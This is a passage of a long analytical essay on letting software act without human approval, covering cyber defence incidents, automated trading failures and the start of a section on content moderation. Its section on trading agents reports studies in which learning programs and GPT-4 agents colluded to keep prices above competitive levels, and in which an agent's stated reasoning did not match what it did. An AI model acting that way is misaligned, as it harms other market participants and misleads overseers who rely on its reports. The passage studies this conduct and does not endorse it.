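Blocking traffic is the most limited response. A firewall or mail filter compares incoming data with known attacks and discards whatever matches, without changing the computers behind it. Isolating a machine cuts nearly all its network connections, usually leaving one open for the security team to examine the machine. The machine still runs, but nobody can use it to fetch files from elsewhere.

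A defender can change a machine's software, for example by deleting a malicious file, stopping a program or installing a patch (a correction to faulty code). A defender can also act on computers owned by others, such as by sending a command that deletes malware from them. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the owner may be a dentist or a school that knows nothing about the attack.

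| Action | Typical trigger | How people undo it | Who may suffer from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | Data that match a known attack | Remove the rule and send the data again | Senders and recipients |
| Isolating a machine | Suspicious behaviour, such as encrypting hundreds of files a minute | Reconnect it | Its users and anyone who depends on them |
| Changing its software | A malicious file, or the release of a new patch | Restore the earlier version, if the machine still starts | Users of every machine that receives the change |
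| Acting on others' computers | Signs that malware is running there | Often only the owner can | Strangers who never agreed to the action |

An owner who installs security software agrees in advance to blocking, isolation and software changes in general, though not to each individual action. Other people who depend on the machine usually haven't agreed to any of this.

### Hospital patients and ransomware

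The best argument for letting software act alone is that attacks do harm while people are still working out what is happening. Ransomware, for example, is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. If it infects a hospital's systems, staff may lose access to medical records, scans and test results.

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) estimated how many patients die because of cyberattacks on American hospitals. They linked a database of attacks to payment records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier draft of the paper counted 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

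A hospital under attack may turn ambulances away, which changes the kind of patient it treats. To avoid this problem, the researchers looked at patients whom the hospital had admitted before the attack began. They compared death rates in four groups:

effect of the attack = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

Here *A*₁ is the death rate among patients who were in a hospital when an attack on it began, and *A*₀ is the rate among patients whose stay there had ended in the previous five weeks. *B*₁ and *B*₀ are the same rates at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state. Patients in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those whose stay has ended, and subtracting the second bracket removes that difference. The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics.

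Neprash and colleagues found by this method that an attack raised the death rate in hospital by 1.27 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 2.1). The increase was 1.40 points when the comparison group was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. The average death rates in the two samples were 3.74% and 3.64%, so these are relative increases of 34% and 38%.

The percentages probably exaggerate the change in these patients' own risk. At the comparison hospitals, patients who were still there on the day of the attack had an unadjusted death rate about 2.8 points higher than the others. If their normal risk was therefore around 6%, an extra 1.27 points would raise it by about a fifth, which is still more than one extra death per 100 such patients.

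The earlier draft found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days, so an attack may have brought some deaths forward or caused people to die in hospital instead of at home. The total also seems modest. According to Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase*, a working version of the study estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years, which leaves out everyone with other insurance.

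The number of patients at an attacked hospital fell by 17% to 24% in the first week, and neighbouring hospitals took most of those it couldn't treat. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in those neighbouring hospitals, but care there can still get worse. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. More ambulances arrived, patients waited longer, and more of them left without seeing anyone.

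The researchers compared attacked hospitals with other hospitals, not quick responses with slow ones, so their results don't directly measure the benefit of faster defence. Hospitals often shut down their own systems to stop an attack from spreading, so isolation can do some of the same harm as the ransomware.

Quick isolation is still better on a rough calculation. Suppose ransomware would disable a hospital's main systems for a week, and isolating them for an hour would stop it. If harm is proportional to the time lost, the attack does 168 times as much harm as the isolation, so isolating the systems is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 168 is real. A technician might reject nearly all the false alarms after ten minutes of checking, but the malware may have spread by then, so it would be better to isolate first and have the technician check immediately afterwards.

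This reasoning is weaker for a computer in a stroke unit, where losing scans for an hour could be fatal. It also treats each hospital's mistakes as independent, which they aren't if thousands of hospitals run the same software.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon, which monitors computers for signs of attack. The company regularly sends out small updates describing new attack methods, and in 2024 Falcon installed these without asking each computer's owner. On 19 July that year, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

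CrowdStrike traced the failure to a rule in the update that had 21 fields, when the program on each computer supplied values for only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the program never needed to look up the missing value. The new rule required that value, so the program looked for it and read past the end of its list into memory it should not have accessed. Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error of this kind stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the update because it was built to expect 21 values.

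The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed did so again every time they started, so they could not download a correction. Staff had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. A technician can normally reverse a software change by restoring the old version, but this change prevented many machines from receiving the old version.

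Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on American hospitals. They used their existing system for detecting ransomware attacks from outside a hospital's network. Every few hours, it checked whether hospitals' internet addresses responded and whether other computers could reach the connections hospitals use to share health records. They counted an address outage when the number of responses differed from the previous two weeks' average by at least two standard deviations.

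They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. They then investigated 1,098 services that had stopped responding:

| Type of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Used in patient care | 239 | Health records, scans, fetal monitoring |
| Used to run the hospital | 169 | Staff rotas, billing, networked printers |
| Used in research | 58 | Clinical trial databases |
| Irrelevant or unidentified | 631 | Donation pages, software still in testing |

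Most services were working again within six hours, but 7.8% were down for more than two days.

The researchers observed the hospitals from outside, so they could not confirm that staff had lost a system or had no other way to see the same records. The study covered only hospitals that used one company's record software, and it could miss services in the cloud or behind firewalls. A threshold of two standard deviations will also pick up some unrelated outages. However, failed connections to health records rose from an average of six a day to 128 on the day of the update, which is hard to explain as chance.

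The study did not measure deaths or injuries, and the ransomware death rate is not a valid estimate for these 759 hospitals because an outage of a few hours is very different from weeks of disruption. Still, some hospitals lost monitoring systems because of the security software they had bought to protect them.

Asking each hospital to approve the update would probably not have prevented the crashes, because a technician would have seen just another small file from a trusted supplier. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the machines first, noticed the problem and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would have to wait longer for protection against a new attack. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for these updates.

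### AI systems that find and repair flaws

Antivirus software removes malware from a computer but may leave the flaw that let it in. AI systems can now find such flaws and write patches for them. In August 2025 the American military research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems examined widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the code.

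The systems typically fed a program large numbers of unusual inputs until one made it fail, while language models read the code and suggested where to look. A system then wrote a patch and tested whether it fixed the failure and kept the program working. The systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

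Companies soon applied similar methods to software in everyday use. In October 2025 Google reported that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with human researchers reviewing each one before submission. OpenAI's Aardvark, announced the same month, also let a person decide whether to accept a patch. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99% of which were still unpatched. The AI was evidently finding flaws faster than people were checking and distributing repairs.

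An AI needs the least approval for steps it can carry out on a copy of the software, where misidentifying a flaw or writing a bad patch won't stop anyone's computer from working. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for an open-source project, normally has to accept a patch before it becomes part of the official version. Someone must also decide when to release it and whether to tell users about the flaw. Many computers then install the new version automatically, while hospitals and factories often test it first.

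Human review by the maintainer is valuable because one person's decision protects every later user. But a patch can pass the tests and still break something they didn't cover, and a maintainer with hundreds of AI-written patches to read may approve them too quickly. Hawley's worry about Patriot crews applies here, since a person who almost always agrees with the machine adds little protection.

Delaying a patch is also risky, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it corrects, then attack unpatched computers. If AI helps them do this within hours, a hospital that waits a month to install the patch is taking a much larger risk than it used to. That is a good reason to shorten the tests, or to try the patch on a few machines a day before the rest.

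### Acting on other people's computers

Some owners never install patches, and their infected machines may attack other computers. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster, malware that copies itself from one computer to another, was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Somebody then released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch, all without the owners' permission.

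The problem was partly how Welchia spread. Each computer it infected then sent out a stream of short messages to find more. If 5,000 machines each tested 100 addresses a second, they would send 500,000 messages a second, even if each one was harmless.

Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that the worm had affected thousands of computers on an unclassified US Navy network. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003) cited a report that three quarters of that network was unusable, and called this the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. According to the trade blog Smarter MSP, Blaster had not even infected the Navy's network, and Welchia also disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand.

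The visa case shows that a machine's condition may reveal little about the harm to people. In Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*, a spokeswoman said that the infection had not damaged CLASS, the department's system for checking visa applicants' names. But the infection had slowed communications "to a crawl", and the delay could have made an applicant miss a flight even though the database was intact.

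Welchia also made some computers less secure. *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) reported a warning from the security company Symantec that the worm could crash a Windows service and that it installed a file-transfer server on every machine it infected. Yet slow defence also contributed to the damage. One of the Navy network's managers said he wished they had installed the Blaster patch two days earlier.

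The FBI has since removed malware from strangers' computers much more carefully. In 2021 hackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind small programs, called web shells, that let them return. A federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove the shells from hundreds of American servers, which it did by sending each shell a command to delete itself. The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in or search for other malware, and it tried to notify the owners afterwards.

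In January 2025 the Justice Department announced a similar operation against PlugX, malware that it said hackers working for the Chinese government had used. French police and a security company had found that PlugX contained a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not affect legitimate files or functions, then obtained nine warrants and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

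As with Welchia, the owners did not approve these deletions. But the FBI had tested its command and sent it to computers it knew were infected, and the command did not spread. The FBI also had to satisfy a judge, who could refuse permission or limit what investigators did. A judge is unlikely to spot a programming error, though, so the warrant protects people more from abuse of power than from a crash. The judge also approves a type of action on thousands of machines rather than each deletion.

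It may be possible to make such an action temporary. In an operation that the Justice Department announced in January 2024, the FBI removed malware from hijacked home and office routers and changed them to block reinfection. An owner could undo the change by restarting the router, but that would leave it vulnerable to reinfection.

The case for acting without the owner's consent is strongest when the infected computer is harming other people and the owner can't or won't fix it. A neighbour may break down a door to put out a fire. But releasing Welchia was more like breaking into thousands of houses at once without knowing what was behind the doors, which is much riskier.

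Some governments may want software that counterattacks without human approval. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons in the Cyber Domain*, expects cyber defence to need software that chooses responses without prior approval, but worries that it will lack judgement about context. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* argues that it is hard for such systems to determine whether a state is responsible for an attack and to keep the response proportionate.

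Better AI may improve that judgement, but it can't supply facts the defender lacks. If an attack comes through a hijacked hospital server, the defender may be unable to tell from the incoming data who controls the server or which patients depend on it. Disabling the server might stop the attack but also cut off a ward. The defender could avoid that risk by blocking traffic from the server at the edge of its own network.

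### Could cyberattacks be an ideal form of war?

Cyber defence, like cyberattack, can involve software that acts on somebody else's machines. In a 2016 chapter, "Cyberwarfare as Ideal War", the philosopher Ryan Jenkins argued that cyberattacks could be morally better than bombing. According to a review of *Binary Bullets*, the book that contains the chapter, Jenkins thinks that conventional war inevitably threatens civilians, whereas cyberattacks could in principle be more discriminating and proportionate. Sands, in another review of the book, writes that Jenkins would prefer a cyberattack to a relevantly similar conventional one.

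The argument is easiest to accept when a cyber attack and a physical attack would achieve the same thing, because it is then hard to see why an army should choose the one that kills people. A bomb that destroys a military computer may kill the technician beside it, while malware could disable the computer and leave the technician unhurt. *Moral Cyber Weapons* (Denning and Strawser, 2014) sets out conditions under which armies should prefer cyber weapons to physical ones.

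Stuxnet, malware used to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, comes close to what Jenkins has in mind. *The Ethics of Cyber Attack* (2020) says that it destroyed 984 uranium-enrichment centrifuges. It also reached 100,000 other computers in 155 countries, even though the Iranian equipment wasn't connected to the internet. It did almost nothing on those computers, because its destructive instructions ran only when it found the particular equipment it targeted.

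In *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, the computer scientist Neil Rowe estimated Stuxnet's collateral damage at $2.9 million and compared this to the cost of a human death. Spread over 100,000 computers, the damage comes to $29 each. On Voorhoeve's view, no number of losses that small could outweigh a life, so Stuxnet would still be better than an air strike that killed one bystander.

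Stuxnet was unusually selective, yet it still spread beyond its target. Military and civilian organisations share networks, software and suppliers. Rowe warns in *Ethics of cyberwar attacks* that a virus aimed at military sites can spread to civilian ones. He adds that attackers often can't see how much damage they have done, because most of it is hidden inside data, and that they may make an attack larger than necessary to be sure it works.

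The NotPetya attack of 2017 shows how much damage malware can do when it spreads by itself. The malware, which several governments blamed on Russia's military, entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It disabled computers at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and many other organizations. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Broughel and Viscusi estimate that every $108.5 million lost in the United States leads to one expected death. At that rate, a $10 billion loss would cause about 92 deaths, though much of the loss from NotPetya was in other countries.

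*The Ethics of Cyber Attack* considers reversible attacks as a possible answer. It gives the example of ransomware, whose effects the attacker could undo immediately and without a visible trace. This may be true of files, since the attacker can hand over the key, but if Neprash and colleagues are right, it is badly mistaken about hospitals, because a key does nothing for a patient who died while the scans were unavailable. The article also repeats a count from 2014 that put deaths from cyberattacks at zero, but such deaths are easy to miss because the death certificate will usually give the patient's illness as the cause.

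Jenkins could reply that these are objections to careless attacks. An attacker could write malware that doesn't spread by itself, and could find out who depends on a target before choosing it. This is reasonable, but it means the ideal is much harder to achieve, because the attacker needs to understand the enemy's civilian networks as well as its military ones. The reviewer of *Binary Bullets* also worries that attacks which are easier to justify would become more common, and that some victims would respond with conventional force.

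If the coalition could have switched off Iraq's power stations with software in 1991 instead of bombing them, engineers would not have needed imported parts to restart the water pumps. Far fewer children might have fallen ill, but only if the coalition had switched the power back on before the clean water ran out.

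## Automated trading

Software that switches off a power station acts on a physical machine, whereas a trading program usually acts on a share or contract that exists as an entry in a computer. A contract is a promise between people, so somebody bears every loss on it. This complicates what otherwise looks like one of the best cases for letting machines act on objects without human approval, since a contract cannot be injured and money can repay the cost of a mistake.

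### From market data to a trade

An exchange continuously publishes the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. A trading program reads these prices and looks for patterns that have tended to come before a profitable price change. For example, the price of a contract tied to an index of American shares may rise a moment before the shares do. The program then chooses how many shares to buy and the most it will pay, and sends an order. The exchange's computer matches the order with the cheapest offer to sell, or the earlier one if two offers have the same price. A program that waits may get a worse price or no trade at all.

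In 2010, Mary Schapiro headed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. She said in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010) that the fastest exchanges could accept and execute an order and reply in less than a thousandth of a second. A firm that made a million trades a day might also send and cancel 90 million orders. A person who spent one second approving each of those 90 million orders would need almost three years to get through them.

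People can still approve the larger decisions. When a pension fund sells a million shares, a manager makes the decision, and a program splits the sale into thousands of small orders to avoid pushing the price down. Traders call the manager's instruction the parent order and the small ones child orders. A human can easily check the parent order but has no time to check the child orders.

An order to sell 100 shares looks the same to the exchange whether the money behind it belongs to a trading firm's shareholders or to a retired teacher who has never heard of the firm. Radin's two wedding rings likewise look the same to a sensor.

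### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how one of Knight's programs went wrong on 1 August 2012.

The program received parent orders and sent child orders to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when it had enough, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

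When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

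Requiring a human to approve each parent order would not have helped, because all 212 were genuine. People could not have approved the individual trades either, because there were nearly 1,500 a second.

People had chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but the company had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but their screen didn't show the limit, and it wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

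Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. The share price fell by about three quarters in two days, and outside investors took control of most of the company in return for $400 million. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other traders paid too much for their shares and others sold at an unusually good price. Much of Knight's $460 million loss went to whoever was on the other side of its trades. Because the loss was mostly a transfer, the earlier estimate of deaths per dollar of destroyed wealth doesn't apply to it directly.

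### The Flash Crash

The Knight failure involved one company's faulty software. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, even though most of the programs involved seem to have worked as their designers intended.

Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated the 2010 Flash Crash together. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their report. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was worth a little over $50,000.

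| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders buy and sell over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
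| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are trading at normal prices again |

A person at the fund company had chosen both to sell and to use the program, which aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule works well if high volume means that many people want to buy. But suppose volume is 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900. If fast traders then pass another 10,000 back and forth among themselves, the program sells 1,800 the next minute, although no new buyer has arrived. The same fund company had once made a sale of this size using manual trading and programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes this time.

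In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to find out what the fast traders did. They identified 16 accounts that traded very often but held few contracts for long. These accounts had made up about a third of all trading over the three days before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their buying also had about the same statistical relationship to the price during the crash as on the days before.

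These results make it hard to blame the crash on fast traders suddenly changing their behaviour. They also show how little protection the traders' usual activity offered, since a market can be extremely busy without containing anyone willing to hold what others are selling. (Prosecutors later blamed a person as well. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing large orders he meant to cancel, which prosecutors said had contributed to the crash.)

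The fall spread from futures to shares. Many firms that normally traded shares all day used programs that paused when prices moved too far, so that staff could decide whether to continue. Some of these firms left the market. With the usual buyers gone, orders to sell at any price reached "stub quotes", offers to buy for as little as a penny that firms had posted only to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price.

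In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, Schapiro (2010) thought human involvement would probably have prevented the trades at absurd prices. A person could plausibly have stopped a single order to sell a $40 share for a penny. But firms that went back to manual trading that afternoon could handle only some of their usual stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. The automatic pauses that brought people back into the decision had also removed buyers when sellers needed them most.

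### Who gains when an exchange cancels a trade

After the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the stock's price at 2:40. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. The officials had to decide which trades counted as mistakes.

Suppose a share was worth $40 at 2:40 and returned to $40 by the end of the day. The cut-off on the way down was $16:

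| What the trader did | What happened to the trades | Result per share |
|---|---|---|
| Sold at $15 | Cancelled | Gets the share back |
| Sold at $17 | Stands | Loses $23 |
| Bought at $17 and kept the share | Stands | Gains $23 |
| Bought at $15, then sold at $38 | The purchase is cancelled but the sale stands | Must buy a share for $40 to deliver it, and loses $2 |

The last trader took a risk by buying when the market needed buyers and had almost none. According to the official report, firms deciding whether to keep trading that afternoon worried that exchanges would cancel one side of their trades. So the possibility of cancellation may have made the crash worse by driving away buyers.

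Most people who lost money got nothing back. Many small investors use stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once it falls to a chosen price. Schapiro said the crash triggered more than $2 billion of these orders. If the shares sold at 10% below the day's closing price, the investors lost over $200 million, and a 60% rule would have cancelled none of those trades.

The exchanges later adopted clearer rules on cancelling trades, which left them less to decide after an error. When Knight's program failed in 2012, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to accept the rest. The decision was hard on Knight but fair to the people who had traded with it in good faith, and it gave other brokers a reason to test their software. Trades are easier to reverse than almost any other action a machine takes on an object, because an exchange has a complete record of them. But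 reversing a trade takes money from somebody who may have done nothing wrong.

### Limits that apply before anyone approves an order

Regulators have mostly accepted that people can't approve each order, and have required limits on what programs can do. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

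Knight was already subject to this rule. It had controls on orders entering the faulty program but no adequate check on those leaving it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

An automatic limit on positions could have greatly reduced Knight's losses without anyone understanding what Power Peg was doing. After 45 minutes, Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it owed. If those positions grew steadily, a $500 million limit would have stopped the program in under four minutes. If losses were proportional to the positions, Knight would have lost about $35 million.

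In the European Union, Article 17 of the financial markets law MiFID II requires firms that use trading algorithms to test and monitor them and to set trading limits. More detailed rules under the law require a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. The function can't undo completed trades, and somebody has to decide to use it. Knight's staff saw that something was wrong but spent their time looking for the cause, and the SEC criticised the firm for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect the system.

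Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone. During the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, traders could still send, change or cancel orders, but the exchange's computer executed none. Trading then restarted with an auction that set a single price for the accumulated orders. The pause helped by giving buyers time to arrive. It was too short for a fund manager to reconsider a $4.1 billion sale, and the program kept selling until about 2:51.

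On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell 9.16%, short of the 10% fall then required to halt the whole American stock market. Regulators soon added pauses for individual stocks that moved 10% in five minutes, and later replaced these with price bands outside which nobody can trade. But if one exchange slows trading while others continue, orders may move to the others, where there may be even fewer buyers. On 24 August 2015 the newer rules caused more than 1,200 halts, mostly in funds traded like shares, and the halts made it harder to value the funds.

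All these measures limit a program's autonomy without requiring a person to approve each action. They resemble the limits on area, duration and number of strikes that the ICRC wants for weapons. Such limits suit trading better, because a broker can state its largest acceptable loss in dollars and a computer can measure how close the broker is to that loss.

### Savings, jobs and food

A price that is wrong for twenty minutes mostly hurts people who trade during those minutes. Longer effects depend on whether savers and companies still trust the market. Schapiro said investors had withdrawn money from share funds every week between the crash and her speech four months later, though she acknowledged there could be many reasons. If savers stay away, companies find it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and may build fewer factories or hire fewer people. This is a reasonable concern,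 but nobody has shown how much, if at all, the Flash Crash reduced employment.

Food is a more serious worry. Farmers and bakers use futures contracts to fix the price of wheat months in advance, and speculators take the other side, hoping to profit. If a poor family spends 60% of its income on food and food prices rise by 20%, it needs another 12% of its income to buy the same amount.

Wheat, maize and rice prices rose steeply in 2007 and 2008. Michael Masters, who managed a hedge fund, told the US Senate in 2008 that index funds had largely caused the increase. These funds buy a fixed mixture of commodity futures for investors, without judging whether the prices are reasonable. Masters thought their purchases pushed up futures prices, which sellers of actual grain then used to set their own prices.

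The agricultural economists Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders disagreed. They found that changes in index funds' holdings generally did not help predict later price changes. Prices also rose for some crops that the funds didn't buy. If speculation had kept grain too expensive, people should have bought less and unsold stocks should have grown, but stocks were low.

This evidence is fairly strong, though it has gaps. A test of whether purchases predict next week's price can miss an effect that happens on the same day. In 2012 Ke Tang and Wei Xiong found that the prices of many commodities had begun to move more closely with the price of oil, especially for commodities in popular indexes. That is hard to explain if index funds had no influence. But prices can move together without being too high, and bad harvests, biofuel policies, oil prices and export bans were all good reasons for food prices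 to rise. Speculation may have added to the increase for a time, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

Even if Masters was right, the problem was the amount of money the funds invested and their indifference to price. A fund manager buying by telephone would have had much the same effect. A crash in wheat futures that lasted twenty minutes would be over before a bakery could change the price of bread, so the debate about hunger gives little support for limiting fast trading.

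### Programs that learn to collude

Trading programs can also harm people when nothing breaks and prices look calm. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which two programs are given an asset's true value and can trade on it for profit. If one program buys a lot of an underpriced asset, it pushes the price up and leaves less profit for the other. Both would earn more if both traded less, but either can gain briefly by trading heavily.

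The programs started without any strategy. They used a simple method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. After every trade, a program updated the estimate for the action it had just taken:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimated value of the next situation)

Each program usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random. These random choices became less and less frequent. The two programs could not communicate. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million consecutive periods.

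The researchers measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. In a market with little random trading by others, the programs reached about 0.75, with profits about 10% above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers disturbed the price to make it look as if one program had traded too heavily. The programs did not react to a tiny disturbance, but after a larger one both traded heavily for about two periods, which reduced their profits, and then returned to trading less. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, collusion fell to zero. The programs had evidently learned to use the price to detect and punish heavy trading, as members of a human cartel might.

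In markets with a lot of random trading, collusion had a different cause. When heavy trading produced a large loss through bad luck, the program rarely tried it again, so its low estimate of heavy trading's value stayed uncorrected. When heavy trading did well through good luck, the program repeated it until the estimate fell to a realistic level. Both programs therefore became too cautious, which happened to be profitable for both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". With either cause, more collusion meant less accurate prices and higher trading costs for others.

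Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, and these programs had none. That is a fair objection to the word, especially where two programs merely trade cautiously. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) similarly warns that high profits alone don't establish collusion. But a saver who gets a worse price loses the same amount whether or not it is called collusion. The lack of an agreement matters more for blame, because competition law mostly looks for communication or shared intent. If two firms each install a program that simply maximises profit, neither has intended to cheat anyone, and the law may give the saver no remedy.

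It is less clear how often this would happen in a real market. Both simulated programs used the same method, and they needed at least 20 million periods to settle in a market whose basic rules never changed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that studies of language models setting prices also usually assume nearly identical agents, and that companies began using such agents too recently for there to be much evidence from real markets.

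### AI agents in markets

Language models may need far less practice. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment in which agents running GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in their instructions moved the prices up or down. In another experiment, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. An agent's written reasoning isn't a reliable check, since the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices too high. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and the survey notes that no single firm's records can show whether agents across a market are colluding or failing together.

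The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn to make market stress more likely because it is profitable. It was also concerned that many firms using similar models could take the same positions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise warns that agents built on the same model may share its errors. Limiting each firm's losses gives little protection against this, because a hundred firms could all sell the same shares while staying within their limits. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI.

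Some agents now shop with ordinary people's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user sign an instruction in advance that sets conditions such as a maximum price, so that the agent can buy something while the user is away. Like a broker's trading limit, this should prevent the worst mistakes, but it does less to prevent small overpayments. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers learned, without any agreement between them, to exploit the biases of customers' agents, which harmed the customers. A $100 limit won't stop an agent from paying $60 for something available elsewhere for $50. The customer may never notice, but 100 million such purchases would cost customers an extra $1 billion.

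## Automated content moderation

Content moderation is the work of finding and removing social media posts that break a company's rules or the law, whether software or people do it. Social media companies use software to find these posts, and the software removes many of them before any employee sees them. Somebody could repay a customer whose shopping agent overpaid, but it is harder to put a price on what a person loses when their post is removed.

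### Is a post an object?

A post is a record in a database, and the company can usually restore it exactly, unlike a wrecked truck. Deleting a post acts on an object if we classify actions by what the system selects. But a post is also a person's speech, so how well the word "object" fits depends on what the software removes and why.

The idea that machines may act more freely on objects than on people fits fake accounts best. Spammers use programs to open accounts in bulk, often with no person behind an individual account. Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. No team of employees could approve each of these actions, and removing such accounts silences almost nobody. But if one in a thousand of the 1.1 billion had belonged to a real person, 1.1 million people would have lost an account.

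People run some networks of fake accounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian network of invented commentators, including fake political scientists, and other fake accounts that spread their posts. Removing the network took away its operators' means of deception more than their chance to speak. But the software may not reliably distinguish such accounts from one that a dissident runs under a false name to avoid arrest.

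When software deletes a genuine post, the purpose is to stop the author from reaching readers, whereas debris landing on a street is an unwanted side effect of firing an interceptor. Deleting the post may be entirely justified, for example if it is a death threat, but the company can't say that the effect on the author was incidental.

Suspending an account goes further than removing a post, because it also stops the person from posting things that break no rule and may cut them off from friends, photographs and customers. A report to the police is about a person from the start. A single file may trigger either step, but both are better described as person-directed.

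### From upload to removal

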